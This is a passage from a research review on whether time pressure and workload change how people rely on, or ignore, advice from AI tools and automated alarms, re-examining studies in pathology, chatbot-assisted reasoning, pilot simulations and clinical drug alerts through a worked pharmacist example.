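The experts put an average weight of 0.49 on the AI's estimates without the countdown and 0.55 with it. But the number of correct assessments that they abandoned for wrong ones on the AI's advice didn't change at all. It was 19 out of 280 in both conditions. (An assessment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a form of genetic testing.)

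These results are compatible. Suppose an expert's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.49, the final estimate is 49.8%. With a weight of 0.55, it is 51%. The AI has slightly more influence in the second case, but both final estimates are far above the 25% mark. A small increase in the AI's weight changes the assessment only when the expert's and the AI's estimates are on opposite sides of the mark and the final estimate is close to it.

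The equal counts are also weak evidence that the countdown made no difference. Even if all 560 decisions were independent, the data would be compatible with a difference of about four percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to the 7% rate. The 280 decisions also include many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If the experts made fewer correct initial assessments under the countdown, the 19 they abandoned would be a larger share of those assessments.

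A higher weight also doesn't necessarily mean more reliance. Rosbach and colleagues calculate the weight by dividing how far an expert's estimate moved by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert ignores the AI but happens to estimate 40% the first time and 45% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate is 60%, her weight is 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. Hurried experts were less accurate even without the AI, with an average error of 15.3 percentage points instead of 13.6. If their estimates also varied more between occasions, their measured weight would rise even if they didn't rely more on the AI.

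In the second paper, Rosbach and colleagues tested whether experts who had made an error followed the AI more readily when it made the same error. For each additional point between an expert's initial estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. But the same drop would appear if time pressure led experts to give more weight to all of the AI's estimates.

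The two papers report the same number of experts, the same design and the same average weights, so they almost certainly describe one experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports the same number of participants and almost the same weights, so it probably draws on that experiment too. If so, the three papers together provide evidence from only one small experiment.

Participants saw examples of cells that the AI had classified, but were not told what kinds of images it tended to get wrong. The researchers had trained it on images from one collection and tested it on images from three, and they attribute its errors on about half of the test images to differences between the collections. If pathologists could recognise images unlike those the AI had trained on, a warning about such images might have helped them predict its errors.

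### Missed deadlines and "cognitive surrender"

People who consult a chatbot can decide whether to ask for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose that such a tool acts as a "System 3" that works outside the brain, alongside the fast System 1 and slow System 2 of dual-process theory. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of the work but keep reasoning about the result, from cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on System 3 by suppressing System 2.

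They tested this in the second of three experiments. Its 485 participants solved seven short problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On six of the problems, participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, so its errors followed no pattern that participants could learn. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per problem, and the others had no limit.

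| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the problem without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on problems with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

In this experiment, hurried participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often than people with unlimited time, and those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that haste makes people surrender to AI. The time limit clearly made people less accurate, but it had no statistically reliable effect on how selectively they followed right and wrong advice (p = 0.10).

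One contrary result comes from Shaw and Nave, who pooled their three experiments and found that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). The analysis covered cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Giving the chatbot's answer counted as surrender, overriding it with the right answer counted as offloading, and overriding it with another wrong answer counted as a failed override.

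Under time pressure, the share of offloading fell by about 12 percentage points to 6%, while failed overrides rose by about 8 points to 14%. That leaves surrender at about 80%, up from roughly 76%. The odds ratio is large because it compares surrender only with successful overrides, which had become rare. Most of the lost successes turned into failed attempts to correct the chatbot. These people had resisted its answer and then couldn't find the right one in time, which is a failure at a later step than surrender. (Shaw and Nave do not explain why the 80% here is higher than the 72.3% in the second experiment.)

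The scoring of missed deadlines makes the comparison even harder. Shaw and Nave scored a problem as wrong if the 30 seconds ran out. If they also counted it as not following the chatbot, and 16% of the timed problems ended this way, missed deadlines alone would account for the drop from 80.3% to 67.4% in following right answers. But people who did answer in time would then have followed wrong answers 86% of the time, well above the 74.6% without a limit. The missed deadlines could therefore mask an increase in overreliance. Separate figures for people who answered in time would show whether there was such an increase.

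Following a wrong answer is also a poor measure of surrender in these problems, because the chatbot gave wrong answers that tempt people even without its help. Someone who decides on 10 cents before consulting the chatbot, and then gets the same answer from it, still counts as having surrendered.

### Hurrying with time to spare

Deadlines can also make people take shortcuts when they have time left. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. The AI was right on half of the 24 reviews. The researchers didn't disclose its accuracy, but it got one of two practice reviews wrong, so participants knew it could err. For a third of the reviews, participants earned a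 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Participants took 20 seconds on average with a time limit, compared with 30 without one. The limit roughly matched the time they would normally have taken, yet they left a third of it unused. They may have wanted a safety margin, or the timer may have made them anxious, as Haduong and Smith suggest.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Under the time limit, both rates fell significantly among people who also saw an explanation of the verdict written by ChatGPT. Both also fell among people who saw the review's most influential words highlighted. These drops suggest that participants became worse at telling good advice from bad, like the people in the study by Zhang and colleagues who switched more erratically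 on hard images. The paper instead concludes that stressed participants relied more on the AI, but people who merely followed it more would have corrected more of their wrong answers.

However, in a statistical model of all the conditions, including one in which people lost money for mistakes, pressure was clearly associated only with abandoning right answers, which is closer to ordinary overreliance. So Haduong and Smith have good evidence that pressure harmed people's use of advice, but weaker evidence about how.

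A deadline may still affect people after it is removed. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people treated aliens in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the AI's advice first, overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the clocks kept up much of their speed after the clocks disappeared, so Swaroop and colleagues assigned different people to each condition in their second experiment, where the effect was clear.

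People still hurried in those later blocks even though time was no longer scarce, so they seem to have learned a faster way of working and kept it. Hua and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues also tested the same people under different time limits, and a habit like this could have hidden part of the effect of those limits in their experiments. In the pharmacist's case, a rushed afternoon could lead her to skip checks the next morning, when she has time for them.

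### Different limits, different results

| Study | Limit | Evidence while deciding | What people knew about the AI's errors | Effect of the limit on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60 seconds suggested, not enforced | Stayed visible | No weak spots; errors were random | Rose from 41% to 59% with advice first, and from 36% to 44% with advice second |
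| Hua and colleagues | Photographs shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | Vanished before the first answer | Overall accuracy of 92.3%, no weak spots | No significant rise, but only two errors per display time |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds, late answers accepted | Blurred after 7.5 seconds | No weak spots | 19 of 280 assessments overturned with and without the limit |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | 30 seconds, late answers scored as wrong | Stayed visible until the deadline | No weak spots; errors were random | 74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it |
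| Haduong and Smith | Bonus only within 30 seconds | Stayed visible | That it could err, but no accuracy or weak spots | Rose significantly with ChatGPT's explanations |

Overreliance increased most clearly where people saw the advice first, could still have checked it, and had not already worked under the other condition. This makes sense, since people under a deadline can only skip a check that they could have made. But the experiments also differ in many other ways, including the task and the AI's accuracy, so comparing them cannot prove that these three features made the difference. That would take an experiment that varied the features one at a time.

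These results only partly support the second premise. Time limits consistently made people's unaided answers worse, so they do take away something people need for good decisions. But that doesn't show whether people under time limits accept more of the AI's errors, and several of the null results are based on too few errors to rule out a sizeable increase. The experiments also can't show whether knowing an error region would have helped, because no participant was told about one.

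They would have been poorly suited to testing it anyway, because all of these limits applied to single cases. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a number of specimens to get through by a deadline, not a countdown for each. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a limit on the whole session did more harm than a limit on each decision. But a session limit also lets people move time from one case to another, and those who know where the AI tends to err can use that knowledge to decide which cases get more time.

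Suppose the pharmacist has 20 minutes for 40 doses, 10 of them for kidney patients. With a countdown of 30 seconds per dose, she has at most 30 seconds for each kidney patient, however well she remembers the warning, because she can't carry over time she saves on the others. With a single deadline at the end, she can spend 10 seconds on each of the other 30 patients and 90 seconds on each kidney patient. The total time is the same, but only the single deadline lets her use what the hospital told her.

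## When pressure makes people ignore the AI

A pharmacist with 40 doses and 20 minutes could also save time by not looking at the AI's suggestions. The third premise of the argument from scarce effort is that people with little effort to spare use a default response, which could be to reject advice. Most experiments on this possibility involve simple alarms in simulators, so they apply to AI advice only by analogy.

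### Alarms and silences

An alarm system's silence is also advice, because it implies that nothing is wrong. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act on an alert, from reliance, the tendency not to act when there is none. Following an AI's advice usually includes both, so "narrow reliance" is a clearer name for the second tendency.

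Suppose the hospital's software checks the doses that doctors enter and sounds an alarm when one looks wrong. Of 100 doses, 20 are wrong. Both versions in the table make 12 mistakes, but of different kinds.

| Version | Wrong doses flagged | Wrong doses missed | Safe doses flagged | Safe doses passed | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only false alarms | 20 | 0 | 12 | 68 | 63% (20 of 32) | 100% (68 of 68) |
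| Makes only misses | 8 | 12 | 0 | 80 | 100% (8 of 8) | 87% (80 of 92) |

False alarms make an alarm less informative, so they should reduce compliance. Misses make silence less informative, so they should reduce narrow reliance.

By the rule for when to check, the pharmacist's 40-second check is worthwhile in a quiet hour if the chance of an error is above 10%. In a busy hour the threshold is 40%, because her time is worth more and her checks catch fewer errors. She should therefore check the false-alarm version's alarms at any hour. When the miss version stays silent, the dose is wrong 13% of the time, so she should check those doses only in a quiet hour. But if another 20 safe doses set off the false-alarm version, only 20 of its 52 alarms (38%) would be right, and in a busy hour she should dismiss them all unread. Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people responding slowly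 or not at all because so many alarms are false. This can be a sensible response to a bad alarm, even though here it would let 20 wrong doses through.

### Busy pilots

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for small camouflaged targets and watch gauges for system failures. Each pilot faced ten 30-second failures, some during easy flying and some while inspecting a target. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots in these last two groups knew that their alarm made mistakes and which kind it mostly made.

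| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, easy flying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average time to respond, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Average time to first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, easy flying | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
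| Small targets found, easy flying | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The imperfect alarms reduced detection only when pilots were busy. In the group with frequent false alarms, nine of the ten failures set off the alarm, yet busy pilots detected fewer than half. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and then, as Wickens and colleagues infer from the delays, spent roughly another seven making sure that the alarm was real. That left little of the 30 seconds, so pilots may have run out of time on many of these failures without ever deciding to ignore the alarm. (The estimate is rough. Pilots without an alarm responded after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked after 19, so the two measures presumably cover different failures.)

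Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges as promptly when it sounded as those with a perfect one. But when it was silent during easy flying, they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did. They seem to have found fewer targets as a result, although the differences in target detection were only marginally significant.

Pilots with frequent false alarms did much worse than pilots with no alarm, which is odd because they could have ignored the alarm and watched the gauges themselves. Perhaps when they were busy they relied on the alarm instead of checking the gauges, and then doubted it when it sounded. The figures for looking time cover only easy flying, so they can't show whether this happened.

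### When false alarms spoil the silences too

Pilots who each see ten failures get little experience of an alarm's mistakes, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran an experiment with many more failures in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In 80 trials of 30 seconds each, 32 students kept a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that took some arithmetic to read. A failure occurred in 40 of the trials. One group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures. A third group had a perfect alarm, and the fourth had none.

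Students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and a flash after each trial showed whether their own response had been correct. In effect, they knew an error region, which was the alarms for one group (44% were false) and the silences for the other (44% were missed failures).

The students with the miss-prone alarm used this knowledge well. They responded to every true alarm, as quickly as students with a perfect alarm, and when the alarm missed a failure, they accepted its silence only 5% of the time. Students with frequent false alarms accepted 35% of the false alarms and 93% of the true ones, but took about four times as long over true alarms as students with a perfect alarm. So they were mostly checking alarms rather than dismissing them unread, which is a much safer kind of low compliance.

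But false alarms also seem to have reduced narrow reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the target drifted before any alarm or failure, a period when students with the false-alarm-prone system could safely have ignored the gauge. Those students had an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone alarm and no more than 131 for those with a perfect alarm or none. The difference between the two imperfect alarms was not significant. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

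A less troubling explanation is that students were preparing for the next alarm. It sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the gauge's safe range changed every time, so it made sense to read the range in advance. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that these students were slow to respond once the alarm sounded. Their slowness doesn't rule out the explanation, because they might have been even slower without preparing. The experiment also had no version without the tracking task, so it can't show how much of the students' behavior was due to load.

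*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found the opposite effect of false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a collision alert that was right about 75% of the time and told them that it could make both false alarms and misses. The pilots were more accurate, and did better on another task, when the alert made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. With the usual two-level alert, this change lowered the share of alarms that were right by only a little, from 78% to 72%, and raised the share of silences that were right from 71% to 82%. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, only 56% of the alarms were right. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be worth accepting if it lets people trust the alert's silences.

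People may also react more strongly to misses than to false alarms, though this depends on how changes in error rates are compared. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. A drop from 98% to 93% in the share of correct silences had the same effect. In percentage points, this suggests a far greater sensitivity to misses. But the share of wrong alarms had tripled (from 10% to 30%), and the share of wrong silences had risen three and a half times (from 2% to 7%), so if people respond to relative changes, they treated the two kinds of mistake much alike.

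### Ignoring alarms that one could check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested more directly whether load makes people ignore alarms. According to Schuler's summary of their four experiments, participants ran a simulated chemical plant alongside another task. When they couldn't check whether an alarm was true, most of them either followed at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. They ignored that many only if half or fewer were true. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. But they did ignore alarms when the other task became more demanding.

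This is good evidence that load can make people reject advice. It also complicates the argument's first premise, that acting on knowledge of an error region takes effort. People ignored alarms when they had more to do elsewhere, but making each check harder did not bring back widespread ignoring. The harder checks may still not have been hard enough to matter, or competition for attention may do more damage than the effort of checking.

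Schuler also combined 22 studies in which people had two tasks and an imperfect aid. On average, people acted on alarms without checking them in 44% of cases and trusted silences without checking in 60%. They switched from mostly checking the aid to mostly following it without checking when about 70% of alarms, or 60% of silences, were right. These thresholds are rough, because only three articles reported how often people checked alarms and only two reported how often they checked silences.

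### Is a poor aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 how reliable an aid has to be before people do better with it than without it. According to Schuler, they compared performance with and without diagnostic aids, using 35 data points from 20 studies, and fitted a line to the results. The benefit disappeared at about 70% reliability, and below that people did worse than without the aid.

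The estimate is a useful warning but not a precise threshold, because reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results. Overall reliability also doesn't show whether the software's errors are false alarms or missed problems. If one dose in a hundred is wrong, software that never sounds an alarm is 99% reliable but catches none of the wrong doses.

The threshold should also depend on how well the person does alone. Suppose a pharmacist judges 85% of difficult doses correctly in a quiet hour but only 60% during a rush. An aid that is right 65% of the time is worse than her own judgment when it is quiet but better when it is busy. She could be right to rely on it during a rush, even though such aids do harm on average across many studies.

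Busy people keep using poor aids. Wickens and Colcombe report that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even if they would do better to ignore it. A poor aid can still free attention for something more important, and Wickens and Dixon found that people with unreliable aids tended to protect their performance on the other task. Drnec and colleagues add that most people keep using automation with predictable errors if it errs no more than about 30% of the time.

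The hospital's AI is above 70% even for kidney patients, so the estimate gives the pharmacist no reason to ignore it.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, drug interactions and overdue care. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite a 2006 review which found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Their own analysis covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders about recommended care, and clinicians as a group accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The records end in 2013, so neither the review's rates nor these are current.

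Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose 5 of every 100 drug alerts matter. A doctor who overrides 95 may have accepted all five that matter or none of them. Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are appropriate because the doctor has information that the software lacks. They did not estimate what share was appropriate, which would have required reviewing more than a million alerts by hand. The high override rates therefore don't show how much the clinicians underrelied on the alerts, and nothing in the study indicates that anyone told them which alerts were most likely to be wrong.

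Ancker and colleagues found that a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. If extra reminders cause the drop, adding one can reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders per visit accepts 0.60 of a reminder on average, whereas one who accepts 14% of four accepts 0.56. But the acceptance rate may have been lower because the extra reminders were less relevant.

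The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. This is weak evidence against an effect of load, because a clinician with more visits may just work more days. The records contained nothing about time pressure, interruptions or multitasking.

Two smaller studies that Ancker and colleagues cite come closer. In a review of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. In a simulation with time limits, clinicians mishandled some alerts through automatic actions without conscious attention. (Ancker and colleagues give the figure as 8 of 211 alerts and as 13%, which don't match.)

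People might also stop noticing an alert they have seen too often. Ancker and colleagues looked for this in six newly introduced reminders and found that acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder that becomes less useful as more patients get vaccinated. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may depend on the alert.

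More recent research describes similar problems but gives no comparable override rate. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff named time pressure as a cause of alert fatigue. They also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

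### Keeping to a first answer

Clinicians tended to respond to a repeated drug alert as they had the first time. If they had overridden the first alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it. Much of this is reasonable, since the patient's circumstances often hadn't changed. But a hurried person also has reasons to stick with an earlier answer that may be wrong.

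Reading advice takes time. Suppose the pharmacist has worked out a dose herself. She is wrong 5% of the time, and reading the AI's suggestion would correct 80% of those errors. With the same loss of 100 per error as before, reading prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. A second of her time is worth 0.2 in the quiet hour and 0.5 in the busy one, so 10 seconds of reading takes time worth 2 when it is quiet and 5 when it is busy. She should therefore read the suggestion only in the quiet hour. If the suggestion were a bare number she could read within two seconds, it would be worth reading in both hours, but a paragraph that took 40 seconds would not be worth reading in either.

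If the AI disagrees with her, she also has to find out which dose is wrong, and if it is hers, change the entry and perhaps ring the doctor again. Keeping her own answer avoids this work. Cao and colleagues found that people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider, which fits this account, but people with less time also have less chance to read the advice. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could let everyone read the advice before timing starts and then vary the time for revising.

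### What favours rejection

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent false alarms | Busy pilots with a false-alarm-prone system detected 42% of failures, compared with 92% without any alarm | Tested under load, but a moderate increase in false alarms helped in another experiment |
| A demanding second task | Chemical plant operators ignored alarms that they could have checked | Tested in a simulation |
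| Advice that comes after one's own answer | Less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, but in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues overreliance still rose slightly under time pressure | Tested, with mixed results |
| Advice that is slow to read | The calculation above, and research in which people took less advice when processing it was a greater burden | Inferred for people under pressure |
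| A weak spot remembered as "this tool is unreliable" | False alarms seemed to make students watch the gauge during trustworthy silences | Inferred |

Nobody in these studies had to remember a warning as specific as the hospital's. After a month, "the AI often gets doses wrong for kidney patients" could easily become "the AI gets doses wrong". A busy pharmacist who remembered only that much might ignore the AI for every patient.

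Suppose she gets 8% of doses wrong when she works them out herself in a hurry, whoever the patient is. If she ignored the AI for all 400 patients, she would get 32 doses wrong. If she accepted every suggestion, she would also get 32 wrong, 20 for kidney patients and 12 for the others. If she used her own doses for the kidney patients and the AI's for the others, she would get 20 wrong. A measure of her average reliance on the AI would put the first two cases at opposite extremes, although her selectivity is zero in both.

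## Whether knowledge of weak spots holds up under load

A pharmacist who remembers only that "the AI gets doses wrong" cannot choose which doses to check. According to the fourth premise of the argument from scarce effort, even knowing the error region does not by itself change what people do by default. If that is right, a pharmacist who remembers that the hospital's warning was about kidney patients will still handle their doses like everyone else's when she is busy. To test this, researchers would need to teach people an error region, vary how busy they are, and compare what they do inside and outside the region. The closest experiments do only part of this, and most are more than fifteen years old.

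### Relying on a tool one distrusts

Pearson et al. (2016) cite Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) for the finding that people rely more on automation when their workload is higher. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a thesis Biros supervised, probably reports the same experiment. The 40 participants, Air Force graduate students and officer cadets, directed simulated aircraft against an enemy while software recommended moves. They could accept a recommendation with one click, or accept all current recommendations at once from a menu. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks.

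Half the participants read in their briefing that an attack on the software had made its recommendations about 15% less reliable. Within each half, some had a light load of aircraft to deal with and others had about two and a half times as many.

| Group | Trust in the software afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, light load | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, heavy load | 4.90 | 84% |
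| Warning, light load | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, heavy load | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered acceptance by 41 percentage points under the light load and by 22 under the heavy one, so the heavier load seems to have roughly halved the warning's effect. Both warned groups gave the software similarly low ratings, so the heavier load did not restore people's trust. The groups without a warning accepted about the same share under both loads, so the heavier load did not make everyone accept more.

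The evidence that load weakened the warning's effect is borderline. Daly found a significant difference between the two warned groups (20 points, with an interval from about 2 to 37), but that comparison doesn't test whether the warning's effect changed. Calculated from his group averages, that change is 18 points, with a p-value of about 0.055.

Everyone who had read the warning answered afterwards that the scenario had involved an attack, so participants had not simply forgotten it. But people can remember something when asked and still not think of it while they are working. Daly describes an earlier experiment by Fields (2001) in which participants could contact someone to verify suspicious information. Some said they had been too busy, which suggests they decided against checking, while others said they had forgotten that they could.

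Daly did not alter the software, so its recommendations were as good after the "attack" as before. The busy group's extra acceptance was therefore not overreliance, and may even have helped them. The briefing didn't identify which recommendations were suspect, so participants could follow the software more or less often but could not focus their doubt on a known area of error.

In Pearson et al.'s experiment, 126 people chose a route for a military convoy, with conflicting advice from an automated tool and a person. Their trust in the tool fell as their workload rose. This doesn't establish that they relied on it less, since Daly's busy participants used software they still distrusted.

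### Warnings about the aid and about oneself

A warning can also describe the mistakes that people make with automation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka tested such warnings with students who steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any instruction with a glance. But they didn't know which instructions were likely to be wrong. Skitka spread the errors evenly over the kinds of event, so there was no error region to discover.

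In an experiment with 80 students, those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. They also missed 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students who had the same tasks but no aid. The other tasks alone evidently left people enough attention to notice these events. Nor did the students with the aid think too highly of it. Afterwards, they estimated that about 82% of its instructions had been right, when the true figure was 94%. So a low opinion of an aid, even an exaggeratedly low one, doesn't stop people from following its mistakes. (Relying on the aid still paid off overall, because students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events and those without it to 83.7.)

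In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the last kind, which explained the errors people make with automation and how to avoid them, made a significant difference. It reduced the number of wrong instructions followed by about a third. The students still followed more than two of the six, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The training also had no effect on how many unannounced events the students missed.

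Adding the word "verify" to every instruction didn't help either, and working with a partner didn't help the person steering. The partner also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so pairs may not have had much more attention to spare than people working alone.

Every student had to steer while monitoring, but Skitka didn't compare heavier and lighter loads. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can still influence people when they are busy, but not how much influence it loses. It also can't show that people become selectively suspicious, because the training made the students more suspicious of instructions in general.

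### Having seen the aid fail

Experience may work better than a warning, because people who have seen an aid fail don't have to work out from a description what to look for. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one for not following instructions. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening readings from the tanks, valves and gas flows. They also had to record one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared about once a minute.

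All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, it worked perfectly for one group but failed to detect 2 of 10 faults for the other. The students then faced 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

While the aid was silent, students who had seen it miss faults opened 19.1 readings per minute, compared with 14.4 among those who had only been warned. When it missed the tenth fault, 18% of the experienced group failed to catch the fault in time, compared with 80% of the others. By the thirteenth fault, the gap had almost disappeared (18% and 22%). The second group seems to have learned more from experiencing one miss than from the warning, which fits the finding by Reichenbach and colleagues that failures affect people more than good experiences do.

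This learning was narrow. When the aid diagnosed a fault, both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. At the last fault, 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair, and the groups did not differ. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse, in that students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found no extra checking while the aid was silent.

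In both experiments, people checked more where they had seen the aid fail, and apparently not elsewhere, even while they had other tasks to do. This selectivity counts against the fourth premise, at least for knowledge that comes from experience. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, however, false alarms seemed to make students more wary when the alarm was silent too. Perhaps people confuse an alarm's two kinds of mistake more easily than they confuse a missed fault with a wrong diagnosis.

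With only 23 students, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a modest spillover from one function to the other. Everyone had the same extra tasks, so a heavier load might still have eliminated the difference. The aid's functions are also easy to tell apart, because it has either raised an alarm or it hasn't, whereas a pharmacist has to find a number on the second page to recognise a kidney patient.

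About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading that would have exposed the mistake. People can learn from experience which readings to check and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### Knowing which situations are difficult

The hospital's memo describes a type of patient, which makes it closer to the warning that Masalonis (2003) gave air traffic controllers in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*. The controllers used an automated tool to look for aircraft on conflicting courses in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned that the tool would do worse in Free Flight.

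These controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, so the warning changed their opinion of it in the right situations. But they performed no better overall than the untrained group. They were more likely to report a conflict both when there was one and when there wasn't. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted but their sensitivity did not improve. If they made this shift only in Free Flight, they were using the warning selectively, but if they made it everywhere, the warning had just made them more willing to report conflicts in general.

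The trained controllers also said they were generally more likely to accept the tool's judgments without question, which was usually the right thing to do. Perhaps knowing where the tool was weak made them comfortable relying on it elsewhere, but confirming that would require comparing how often they accepted its judgments in the two kinds of traffic.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested how workload affects monitoring, though it didn't teach people where the automation tended to fail. In the study, 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, once with a low workload and once with a high one. They detected fewer of the automation's failures when the workload was high. They also overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

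Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention roughly equally among the displays. Someone who knew the reliabilities would have had good reason to watch the 70% display more closely. But participants who had to discover the differences themselves may never have done so, particularly while busy, and in that case their equal attention doesn't show a failure to use knowledge.

| Study | What people knew | Load | Selectivity |
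|---|---|---|---|
| Daly | Overall reliability had dropped by about 15% | Varied, by a factor of about 2.5 | Not measured |
| Skitka | The aid was imperfect and the gauges always right; some also learned about automation bias | Present, not varied | Not measured |
| Bahner and colleagues | Failures might occur; some had seen the aid miss faults | Present, not varied | Measured between the aid's two functions |
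| Masalonis | One group knew that the tool was weaker in Free Flight | Real-time traffic for both groups | Found in trust, unclear in behavior |
| *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* | Differences between the displays, if they noticed them | Varied | Attention about equal across displays |

Of the experiments here, only Daly's varied both knowledge and load, and the knowledge was a general warning. His results suggest that load reduces the effect of such a warning but does not eliminate it. It is not yet known whether load does the same to knowledge of where an AI makes errors.

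### A trial registered in 2026

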